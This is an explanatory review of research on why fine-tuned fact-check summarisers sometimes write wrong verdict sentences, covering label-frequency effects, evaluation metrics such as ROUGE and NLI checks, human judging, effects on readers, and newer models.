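Nobody appears to have tested whether the frequency of a verdict sentence causes hallucinated verdicts. The best evidence comes from other tasks, where researchers fine-tuned models on deliberately unbalanced data and found that common answers displaced rare ones. This result may not carry over to summarisation, mainly because those models had no article to read.

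### Uncertainty where hallucinations begin

If models fall back on frequent text when they are uncertain, they should be more uncertain where hallucinations begin. Van der Poel and colleagues looked for this in XSUM, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a BBC journalist. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p(y \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

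The sum covers every token the model could write next. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Maynez and colleagues had published human annotations for 500 of the summaries, marking the passages that the article does not support. Van der Poel and colleagues turned these into labels for individual tokens and ran two summarisers over the texts. One was BART, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on XSUM, and the other was trained only on XSUM. BART's average entropy was 3.115 at the first token of a hallucinated passage and 2.390 at non-hallucinated tokens. If the logarithms are natural, these values are equivalent to choosing among about 23 and 11 equally likely tokens, respectively. The other model's averages were 4.197 and 3.689.

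An appendix table in the same paper lists these figures under the opposite models and gives 3.811 instead of 3.689. The changed figure would reduce the second difference from 0.51 to 0.39. Either way, both models were more uncertain where a hallucination began.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because journalists wrote the summaries. Each "hallucination" is a detail that a journalist added from outside the article, and the models' predictions were less certain where that detail began. The models' own errors might not begin with the same uncertainty. The comparison is also between the first token of each hallucinated passage and all faithful tokens, many of which are easy to predict because they finish a word or a familiar phrase. Later tokens in the hallucinated passages had about the same entropy as faithful ones.

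The measurement does not involve frequency either. Van der Poel and colleagues took the part of their hypothesis about frequency from earlier work on other language tasks and used it to design a decoding method.

Entropy would also need a different baseline in a verdict sentence. If a model has written "We rate this claim" and only PolitiFact's six ratings can follow, its entropy is at most $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, even if all six are equally likely. That is lower than the average for a faithful token in XSUM. A useful test would compare the entropy just before correct ratings with the entropy just before wrong ones.

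### Content that comes from the fine-tuning data

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) worked with three graduate students to check 800 summaries that BART had written of XSUM articles. The summaries contained 2,838 entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers. The articles supported 68% of them. BART had added about 30% that were absent from the articles, made up of 15.5% that were true and 14.8% that were either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 2% misrepresented something in the article.

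One article mentioned only a "Mr Juncker", and BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". To find out where BART had learned such facts, Cao and colleagues trained two models, one on XSUM and the other on CNN and Daily Mail news stories, to predict an entity removed from a summary, given the article and the rest of the summary. The XSUM model gave many of BART's true additions a high probability, while the other model gave them a very low one. This suggests that BART had learned them during fine-tuning and not from the much larger body of text it was originally trained on.

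The researchers then looked up each true addition in the ten most similar documents from each collection. Entities to which the XSUM model gave a far higher probability appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSUM documents and 0.77 times in the others. For entities to which it did not give a higher probability, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46.

A fine-tuned summariser can therefore add content from its training examples that is not in the article. This was already fairly clear for verdict sentences, since a model trained on LIAR++ put PolitiFact's ending on a Full Fact claim. The study gives little evidence on whether frequency makes the added content wrong. Cao and colleagues traced only the true additions back to XSUM. The false ones tended to have a low probability with or without the article, whereas a stock sentence should have a high probability without it.

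BART's false additions thus look more like guesses among many possible names than like habitual phrases. This is evidence against frequency as a general explanation of hallucination, but it is weaker evidence where verdicts are concerned, because with only six ratings, even a guess will usually be a common word. Cao and colleagues also excluded misrepresented entities from their experiments, although these are the errors most similar to a verdict that contradicts its article.

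### When one answer outnumbers another

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. When asked to name outstanding female AI scientists, a model called OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers call this "knowledge overshadowing", where the model bases its answer on one part of a question, here "AI scientist", and ignores another, here "female".

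To test whether unbalanced data causes such errors, researchers fine-tuned five models on questions about invented facts. One question asked when Rickard Macleod had conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer was 2028. Other questions asked for the location of an event or a person's gender, or contained a "not" that changed the answer. For each example with a rare answer, the training data had 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples with a common one.

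Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave the common answer when the rare one was correct. They divided this by how often it gave the common answer when that answer was correct, to adjust for models that had not learned the common answer well. The table shows the resulting error rates, in percent, for two of the four tasks.

| Model | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Location, 10:1 | Location, 100:1 |
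|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) | 23.1 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-410m | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

The error rate rose with the imbalance in every task. Because the researchers set the imbalance themselves, this is good evidence that it caused the errors. The larger models also tended to do worse, but with 100 common answers to each rare one, GPT-J made more errors than the slightly larger Llama on the location questions.

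These five models also differ in design and original training, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. A separate experiment with random strings of tokens included five sizes of the same model, Pythia. Averaged across the four ratios, the error rate was 77.3% for the smallest (160 million parameters), close to 78% for each of the next three, and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). Size seems to matter, but much less than the table suggests.

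The main difference from fact-checking is that the researchers assigned the dates at random. Nothing about Macleod's research suggests 2028, so a model could only memorise the date. A fact-check article contains reasons for its rating, and thousands of training examples show how the two are related. The experiment shows what happens when a model fails to use the part of its input that distinguishes one case from another, but not how often a summariser fails to use an article.

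### A formula for the error rate

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) related the error rate to three variables. Popularity, $P$, is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. Length, $L$, is the length of the whole input divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. The third variable, $S$, is the size of the model. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, only one of the seven words, "singer", distinguishes the rare case, so $L$ is 7. A model that overlooks "singer" may answer "Kim Jong Un".

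With the other two variables held constant, the error rate $R$ follows these equations:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The researchers estimated the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ from experiments. Because of the logarithms, multiplying a variable by a given factor always adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. For example, going from 2 to 4 common answers per rare one raises the error rate as much as going from 50 to 100.

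The equations were fitted to models trained from scratch on random tokens, then used to predict the error rates of models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or four percentage points when the actual rate is 50%. That is accurate for equations fitted to meaningless text, and it suggests that the effect does not depend on the subject matter.

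It is less clear whether the formula applies to verdicts. In the PolitiFact collections, False outnumbers True by between 1.2 and 3.4 to 1, while the experiments covered ratios from 2 to 100. The formula must also fail somewhere below that range, because it gives negative error rates when the ratio is low enough. If it did hold, raising the ratio from 1.2 to 3.4 would have 45% of the effect of raising it from 10 to 100. On the time questions, the larger increase raised Llama's error rate by 25 points, so the smaller one would raise it by about 11, though the constants for verdict sentences could be quite different.

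The fine-tuning sets were also tiny. One had five events with the answer "Dubai" and one, a company's move from Paris to London, with the answer "Istanbul". Zhang and colleagues observe that after going through such examples 40 times, the models tended to give the common location whatever the event was. This looks a lot like a model writing "False" after "We rate this claim" whatever the article contains. But the events in the set give no clue to their supposed locations, so a model loses little by ignoring them.

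The same paper includes a task in which the input does determine the answer. For example, the model is told to complete "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts", although the proverb ends in "words". On a published set of such tasks, without fine-tuning for them, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the required ending 28.8% of the time and Mistral-7B 31.3%. The wrong answers may not all have been the usual endings, but the result suggests that a familiar phrase can override explicit information in the input. A proverb is harder to override than a verdict sentence, however, because it nearly always ends the same way, while "We rate this claim" has several common endings.

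The length of a fact-check may affect verdicts too. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive. When they put "a dead cat" in a longer description of the experiment, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the usual version with a living cat. This is a single example, but the verdict of a fact-check can similarly depend on one sentence in a thousand-word article.

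An unbalanced training set does not always cause such errors. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) describes a comparison of five versions of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as classifiers on balanced and unbalanced data. The researchers expected greater imbalance to make the models favour the common categories, but found no sign of this, and some models did slightly better with unbalanced data. However, one of their main measures is based on how well a model ranks examples, and a model can rank a true claim above most false ones and still label it false. The result fits the odds calculation in the previous section, where frequency matters little if the input gives strong evidence.

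### Other explanations for the 2023 report

Russo and colleagues could have seen the same errors even if frequency had no effect, because the shortened article may have lacked the deciding evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence matters for two Llama models that label claims using documents from a search. Replacing the search results with evidence selected by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points on four datasets.

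Missing evidence alone does not explain why a model would write "false" rather than "true". Frequency could explain that choice, so the two explanations are compatible. Missing evidence could explain the errors without frequency only if the remaining text pointed to the wrong verdict. That can happen. On social media claims about climate change, the same two models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with the search results than with no evidence.

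Another possibility is that articles confirming a claim contain language that sounds like a refutation. A journalist may quote opponents who call the claim absurd before showing that it is right, or begin with figures that seem to contradict it, as in the PolitiFact article on Canadian jobs. A model that reacts to the tone would reject some true claims regardless of how common each rating was in training.

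If so, models that had never been fine-tuned on fact-checks should make the same mistake. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, gave such models a claim and its fact-check article, which stated the verdict explicitly. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 score of about 0.9 on false claims. Its scores on true claims were lower, but always above 0.6.

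This gap may not support the explanation based on language, because the test set had about 745 false claims and 305 true ones, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer category. An unbiased model that judged 85% of each group correctly would still score 0.89 on false claims and 0.77 on true ones. Fontana and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the imbalance in the test data. They also counted claims with mixed ratings as false, so some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the models.

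Borderline ratings could have had a similar effect in 2023 if Russo and colleagues counted claims rated Mostly True as true. But this explains confusion between neighbouring ratings better than the error they reported, because False is three steps below Mostly True on PolitiFact's scale. A model that was merely too strict would more often have written "Half True".

Finally, a model may lean towards one answer before any fine-tuning. Usmanova and colleagues found that models predicted "Refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, a set of claims from the open web. This could be an effect of frequency, since that label makes up nearly 60% of the training data. But a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning also predicted "Refutes" for more than 85% of the claims in a climate dataset where "Supports" is the most common label.

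Other models lean the opposite way. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, without fine-tuning for the task, Mistral-7B accepted 88% of 999 claims, while Qwen2.5-14B accepted 25%. The models in the 2023 study were much smaller and had learned to summarise news, so their initial leanings could have differed from both.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

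The deciding experiment would keep the articles fixed, vary how common False endings are in the training data, and count how many true claims the model calls false. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Usmanova and colleagues used fact-checking data without varying the ratio of labels. Zhang and colleagues did vary the ratio, but they didn't use articles.

Simply adding more fact-checks of false claims would change the articles as well as their endings. PolitiFact, for instance, rates most of the social media posts it checks as false, so the model might learn to distrust anything about a viral post. *M4FC* (2025) describes an extreme case, a multilingual dataset in which some languages have only false claims because many fact-checkers outside the English-speaking world never write about true ones. A model trained on it could predict the verdict from the language of the claim.

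A cleaner method is to keep every article and explanation but delete the verdict sentence from some of the training texts. Researchers could make three versions of the data, each with 800 verdict sentences. The verdict would be False in 25% of these sentences in the first version, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. If the ratings in LIAR++ are distributed as in LIAR, it has about 1,000 claims rated True and 1,800 rated False or Pants on Fire. That is enough for all three versions, with about 400 true claims left over for testing. Researchers would leave out the intermediate ratings to keep the comparison simple.

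A model might learn to omit the verdict after true claims, because in some versions of the training data most texts about true claims would have none. The researchers could work around this by adding "We rate this claim" to each generated explanation and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Doing the same before fine-tuning would show whether one verdict was already more probable.

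The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of more False endings on true claims | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | More of them called false | Fewer false claims should be called true |
| Missing evidence | None by itself | Restoring the deciding sentence should remove most errors |
| Refuting language | None | Errors should be concentrated in articles that quote doubts or contrary figures |
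| Borderline ratings | None | Errors should be rare among claims rated fully True |
| Initial leaning | None | The model should favour the same answer before fine-tuning |

More than one explanation may be right, so the researchers should test each article with and without the sentence that settles the claim. If frequency matters mainly when evidence is missing, adding False endings should cause many more errors when that sentence is removed, but few when it is kept.

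A variation could test whether the cause is a common rating or a common sentence. The training data would have equal numbers of True and False endings, but the False endings would all share one wording while the True endings used four. The model would have to write its own ending this time, because supplying the opening words would remove the choice between wordings. If beam search then produced more wrong False verdicts than it did when both ratings had equally varied wording, the repeated sentence would be responsible.

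## How can the fault be detected and counted?

Russo and colleagues compared their 960 configurations with ROUGE, which barely registers a wrong verdict sentence. Suppose a model reproduces a journalist's verdict text exactly, except that the last word is "False" instead of "True". If the text has 114 words, the average for LIAR++, then 113 of them match and

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times 113}{114 + 114} = \frac{113}{114} \approx 0.99$$

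The best system of 2023 averaged 0.476 on the same measure. ROUGE-2 is no better at detecting the change, which breaks only one of the 113 pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is also about 0.99. A correct verdict text written in the model's own words could easily score half as much.

Averaging over many texts hides the error further. Getting the rating word right adds at most about 0.009 to a text's ROUGE score. If a model got that word wrong in one text out of ten, correcting every error would raise its average by less than 0.001. When researchers choose between systems by ROUGE, a difference in the number of wrong verdicts will therefore almost never decide the choice.

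### Counting verdicts by rating

A direct count uses only the verdict sentence. A program can find the sentence by its stock phrases ("We rate", "We rule", "meets our definition of"), read off the rating and compare it with the fact-checker's. It has to look for "Mostly True" and "Half True" before "True", since the longer labels contain the shorter one. Somebody should also read a sample of the outputs, in case the model words the verdict in a way the program doesn't recognise.

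The results belong in a table with one row for each correct rating. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims and only two ratings:

| Fact-checker's rating | Model writes "True" | Model writes "False" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (200 claims) | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| False (800 claims) | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 claims, an accuracy of 90%, but it calls 40% of the true claims false. A model that always wrote "False" would still reach 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, is more informative. It is 79% for this model and 50% for the model that always writes "False".

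Of the model's 860 "False" verdicts, 80 (9%) are wrong. This share depends on the mix of claims. If half of the claims were true and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would be 29%. The error rates in the rows are therefore easier to compare between datasets.

The number of true claims in a test also limits how rare an error it can detect. Russo and colleagues wrote that the error happened "occasionally". If that means one true claim in 20, a test with 59 true claims has a 95% chance of turning up at least one error. If it means one in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 true claims for the same chance, which is probably more than LIAR++ contains.

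### What a wrong verdict does to readers

True claims would need their own row even if the two kinds of error were equally common, because there is some evidence that wrongly calling a claim false affects readers more. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

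Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT's answers. Among those asked whether they believed the headlines, seeing the answers reduced belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had mislabelled by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19 points). DeVerna and colleagues report that ChatGPT's correct answers did not significantly affect belief. Overall, its answers did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, whereas human-written fact-checks improved this by 18 points.

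The 12.75-point drop comes from only four headlines, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment couldn't measure that opposite error. DeVerna acknowledged in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that this version of ChatGPT was already outdated.

A later study with a newer model, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), did measure both errors. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a chatbot and then rated their trust again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, could search the web, and had instructions to lean left or right. They began every answer with a verdict. The table shows the average change in trust in each of the two experiments.

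| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false changed trust two to four times as much as wrongly calling a false one true. It also changed trust about as much as a correct verdict did, so people apparently couldn't tell when the chatbot was wrong. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this study measured trust instead of belief and had no separate group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it isn't an exact replication. The chatbots' errors also weren't randomly assigned, so the headlines they misjudged may have been ones on which people were easily swayed.

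Neither study used summaries of fact-checks. A summary that supports a claim and then rates it False might make a careful reader suspicious when a wrong but internally consistent answer would not. A reader who looks only at the rating would miss the contradiction.

### Ratings in between and missing verdicts

With PolitiFact's six ratings, an evaluation also has to distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict these ratings from machine-written summaries of web pages. It chose the exact rating for 33% of the test claims. Its "soft accuracy", which also counts a neighbouring rating as correct, was 74.5%. Its mean absolute error, the average number of steps between the predicted and correct ratings, was 0.99.

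Soft accuracy makes sense because even professionals can disagree about whether a claim is Half True or Mostly True, but it is very lenient. A classifier that saw the claim, the speaker and the venue, without any evidence, had a soft accuracy of 68%.

The mean absolute error has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how large individual errors are. An average of 1 could mean that every rating is one step off, or that three quarters are exactly right and the rest are four steps off, which is the distance from True to False. Chen and colleagues' other figures rule out the second possibility for their classifier, since 41.5% of its predictions were one step off and its larger errors averaged about 2.3 steps. None of these measures shows whether the errors made claims seem more or less true than they were. A table that counts each combination of the six correct and six generated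 ratings does. Its most useful single figure is the share of claims correctly rated True or Mostly True that the model rates False or Pants on Fire.

Some generated texts have no verdict sentence, and how an evaluator counts them can change the result greatly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data from the 2024 experiment, counts ChatGPT's "unsure" answers as wrong and gives it an accuracy of 52%. Leaving those answers out would give 21 correct out of 25, or 84%. Both figures are correct, but the first treats an unsure answer as equivalent to misinformation, and the second rewards a model for avoiding difficult claims. It is better to add a third column to the table for missing verdicts. Before recording a text there, the evaluator should check whether it expresses a judgement in other words, such as "the senator's figure is inaccurate".

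### Automatic consistency checks

Counting ratings requires a fact-checker's rating for every claim. Another approach is to compare the verdict sentence directly with the source using natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The sentence "We rate this claim False" doesn't state what is false, so the evaluator has to expand it before a model can check it against the article. In an invented example, a mayor claims that the city planted 12,000 trees last year. The expanded verdict is "The city did not plant 12,000 trees last year", which the planting records in the article contradict.

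Natural language inference (NLI) models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and they did poorly when researchers gave them whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) partly solved this by splitting the source and the summary into sentences, scoring the pairs and combining the scores. On six collections of summaries, this method had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five percentage points above earlier work.

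An accuracy of 74.4% is too low for counting a rare error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 verdict texts are wrong and the method judges 74.4% of both the good and the bad texts correctly. It will catch about seven of the wrong ones but also flag about 253 of the 990 correct ones, so only about one flagged text in 35 will actually be wrong. The method could still reduce how much text people have to read, but it would miss about a quarter of the errors.

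Fact-checks are especially difficult for sentence-by-sentence methods because they quote statements before judging them. Russo and colleagues found that articles repeat about 80% of a claim's wording and spread it throughout the text. Suppose the article on the mayor's trees quotes an opponent as saying "The city planted nowhere near 12,000 trees" and refutes this ten paragraphs later. A method that keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence will treat the quotation as support for the wrong verdict. Quoting a false claim can also make the verdict "True" look well supported.

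A model that reads the whole article can in principle recognise that the journalist later rejects the quotation. However, if the evaluator cuts off the end of an article that is too long for the model, the remaining text may include the quotation but not the refutation. Both methods also have trouble with ratings that depend on missing context. For example, an NLI model could reasonably find that PolitiFact's article entails the claim about Muslim nations and the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the right rating is Half True.

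Newer checkers identify the kind of error as well. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, use six types:

- Predicate errors misstate an action or relation, for example by reporting a forecast as something that has happened.
- Entity errors name the wrong person, organisation or thing.
- Circumstance errors get details such as the time or place wrong.
- Co-reference errors attach a pronoun or an action to the wrong subject.
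- Discourse link errors reverse the order of two events, or cause and effect.
- Extrinsic errors add information that the source does not contain.

The researchers had language models insert these errors into accurate summaries, then manually checked 519 examples for a test set. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of only 49% at naming the type of error or recognising that there was none. It identified just 41% of the error-free texts as error-free, a serious drawback in a tool for counting rare errors. A model with 8 billion parameters that Bai and colleagues trained on similar examples reached 92%. When a different language model had inserted the errors, the smaller model scored 82%, compared with 45% for the best general-purpose model tested. But on six other collections, where the task was only to judge whether a text was supported, GPT-5 averaged 85.9 on an F1 scale of 0 to 100 and the smaller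 model averaged 83.7.

A hallucinated verdict is closest to a predicate error, since it presents evidence that confirms a claim as refuting it, though it doesn't exactly match any of the six types. But the inserted errors alter one or two sentences, and a checker can usually find them by comparing those sentences with a few in the source. Checking a rating may require weighing the whole article. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a checker can detect wrong verdicts.

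### What human judges can add

Kotonya and Toni defined three kinds of coherence for explanations. To measure each kind, five annotators judged 25 explanations written by journalists, and three NLI models judged the whole test set. The table shows the share of journalists' explanations that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Requirement | Annotators | NLI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | Every sentence entails the claim | 76.8% | 1.3% to 8.7% |
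| Weak global coherence | No sentence contradicts the claim | 98.4% | 75.9% to 87.6% |
| Local coherence | No two sentences contradict each other | 65.6% | 52.1% to 55.2% |

Taken literally, the first two criteria would penalise any correct explanation of why a claim is false. Kotonya and Toni allowed for this by treating a contradiction as neutral when the claim's label was False. For true claims, weak global coherence is close to what an evaluator needs, because a sentence that rejects the claim violates it. Local coherence detects a wrong verdict only if the rest of the text supports the claim. It also produces many false alarms, since the annotators found contradictions in about a third of the explanations journalists wrote.

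Kotonya and Toni concluded that NLI was a reliable substitute for people in judging weak global coherence and local coherence, but their results for generated explanations cast doubt on this for weak global coherence. According to the annotators, 88.8% of one model's explanations had weak global coherence, compared with 76.8% of another's. With each of the three NLI models, the difference was less than one percentage point. With 25 examples, the difference the annotators found could be partly due to chance, and the researchers called for a larger study.

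Another way to test an explanation is to ask people what rating it implies. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, showed annotators a claim and an explanation without the rating, and asked them to choose "true", "false" or "insufficient". For 30 explanations made of sentences copied from PolitiFact articles, one annotator matched the original rating 20 times and the other 11 times. Each found five explanations insufficient. The paper leaves these out of its success rates of 80% and 44%; including them would lower the rates to 67% and 37%. The two annotators evidently drew very different conclusions from the same text, so a reliable count would need more of them.

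One could adapt this method to hallucinated verdicts by deleting the verdict sentence before annotators read the text. If the deleted sentence was "We rate this claim False" but most annotators infer "true" from the rest, the error is confined to that sentence.

Chen and colleagues asked people to grade summaries against their sources as faithful, containing a minor factual error, containing a major factual error, or completely wrong. Of 200 summaries by a version of GPT-3.5 that had been shown examples, 82.5% were faithful, 6.5% had minor errors, 8.5% had major errors and 2.5% were completely wrong. The annotators' agreement was 0.30 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues found that many disagreements were about how serious an error was.

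Graders would probably disagree about hallucinated verdicts for the same reason. If a text has 113 correct words and one wrong one, one grader might see a minor error and another might judge the whole text wrong. Asking graders a yes-or-no question, whether the verdict contradicts the source, avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues could also have used this question to count a problem they mention only in a footnote. When they asked the model to summarise several documents together, it often added conclusions such as "therefore, the claim is refuted by the document", which they found unreliable but did not count.

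In the invented table of 1,000 claims, the program found 100 verdicts that disagreed with the fact-checker, so people can check just those 100 against the text the model received. If that text supports the fact-checker's rating, the verdict is hallucinated. If shortening the article removed the deciding evidence, the verdict is still wrong but may not contradict anything the model was given, so the evaluator should count it separately.

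## Do newer and larger models still do this?

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a newer model on PolitiFact's fact-checks and counted its wrong verdict sentences. The 2023 summarisers had fewer than a billion parameters, while most models in more recent studies have 7 billion or more. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that such models still pick up stock phrases, and that fine-tuning can make them keep a verdict after the evidence for it is gone. They also show that when several current models fail to recognise a true claim, they mostly decline to judge it instead of calling it false, but PolitiFact's six ratings don't include an option to decline.

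### A summariser trained only on false claims

*EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2023 experiments and comes from the same research group. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,152 records from its eight-language dataset and kept 245 for testing. With English instructions, fine-tuning raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 0.325 to 0.387. Professional fact-checkers also gave the fine-tuned models the highest ratings.

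In the published examples, the English and German reference texts open with "The claim is false", and so do all four texts that the fine-tuned models generated for those claims. The Spanish reference and both Spanish outputs open differently. The models may have learned a separate style for each language, much as one Pegasus model in 2023 learned separate styles for PolitiFact and Full Fact. However, one of the Spanish outputs ends by adding that the claim is therefore false, which the fact-checker had not stated.

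All of these verdicts are right, but they could hardly have been wrong, because the dataset contains no true claims. A model that learned only from this dataset would assign infinite prior odds to False, and no article could outweigh them. A real model would be less rigid because it keeps some of what it learned before fine-tuning, but nothing in this training rewards it for checking the article before it writes "false". If frequency causes hallucinated verdicts, these models should produce many of them when given true claims, but the researchers had no true claims to test this with.

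The step-by-step test, in which the model labelled 237 of 245 claims False, doesn't fill this gap because it had no true claims either. That model had also not been fine-tuned, and its instructions began with the statement that it would receive "a misleading claim". Its eight True labels may not all be mistakes, because the dataset includes claims that only lack context, and the information in those claims can be accurate.

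One-sided test data can also produce misleading rankings of models. In one part of *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about scientific papers, every correct answer is "Supported". Qwen2.5-7B, the older and smaller model, gave that answer 85.2% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 83.1% of the time. The researchers attribute Qwen's lead to a habit of answering "Supported" rather than to better checking, and say the same habit hurts performance on the parts of the benchmark with mixed answers.

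### Stock phrases after 200 examples

A second study from the group, *Face the Facts!* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2025), shows that a model needs little fine-tuning to take on a style. This time the system had to search Full Fact's articles for its own evidence. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on claims in three styles: Full Fact's neutral wording, social media posts and emotional posts. They then fine-tuned the best model, Llama 2 13B, separately on about 200 examples of each style.

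ChatGPT wrote the reference answers to the posts, and people edited them. The answers contained phrases such as "I understand your frustration" and "It is important to note that", and the fine-tuned models reproduced such phrases. When a post claimed that face masks lower oxygen levels, one model replied "Thank you for sharing this information" and then explained that the information was wrong.

Fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because the models used similar phrases without it. Their instructions were to match the claim's style and respond to any emotion in it, and all five were chat models or had been trained to follow instructions. The study therefore shows that newer models readily write stock phrases, but not that 200 examples are enough to teach them one. Unlike a stock rating, a stock expression of sympathy is also harmless, because it makes no statement about the claim.

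The researchers seem to contradict themselves about whether fine-tuning made the texts less faithful. They write in the introduction that it "reduces contextual accuracy", but in the results section they report better faithfulness and less shared wording. The table shows the scores for Llama 2 13B, averaged over the three styles. The first three measures compare the output with the evidence the model received, and the last compares it with the reference answer. The last two rows use BARTScore, which is based on the probability another language model assigns to one text given the other. Scores closer to zero are better.

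| Measure | Articles, before | Articles, after | Extracts, before | Extracts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| SummaC | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| BARTScore | −1.89 | −2.08 | −1.89 | −2.21 |
| Similarity to reference | −2.73 | −2.59 | −2.77 | −2.69 |

The two statements are about different measures. "Contextual accuracy" fits the fall in ROUGE, which Russo and colleagues attribute to the model copying less of the evidence word for word. Copying less is not an error, and ROUGE also falls when a text gets shorter, because it partly measures how much of the article the text covers. A 90-word text copied entirely from a 900-word article scores at most 0.18, and a 50-word text at most 0.11.

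SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence NLI method, is a better guide to faithfulness, and it rose slightly. The improvement seems to come almost entirely from the neutral claims. With whole articles, the fine-tuned models scored 0.53 on neutral claims, but only 0.33 on social media posts and 0.31 on emotional ones. Those two lower scores are about the same as the average for the five models before fine-tuning. Expressions of sympathy may partly explain the difference, since a fact-checking article doesn't entail a sentence like "I understand your frustration". BARTScore, which the researchers also use to measure faithfulness, got slightly worse. Fine-tuning therefore had no clear effect on faithfulness, and none of these averages would reveal an occasional wrong rating.

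### The errors that remain in better summarisers

Large general-purpose models make few errors when they summarise news. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, had 14 models from 2023 and 2024 summarise 1,278 news stories. GPT-3.5 then split the summaries into statements and judged whether the story supported each one. It judged 3% of GPT-4's statements unsupported, compared with 2% for Llama 3 70B, 4% for Llama 3 8B and 70% for the weakest model, Alpaca 7B. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 91%, so differences of one or two points mean little.

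Of 100 unsupported statements examined from the more capable models, 83% misrepresented the story and 17% added something from outside it. Most of the additions came from one small model, OLMo 7B. BART made far more additions than misrepresentations on XSUM, but XSUM's own summaries contain outside details, so models trained on them learn to add such details.

A hallucinated verdict misrepresents the article being summarised, so it is the kind of error that persists in better models. But the 83% figure is a share of errors, not of summaries, so if 3% of a model's statements are unsupported, about 2.5% of its statements misread the source. News summaries also seldom end by judging whether a claim is true, which takes more than reporting what a story contains.

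### What happens when the evidence disappears

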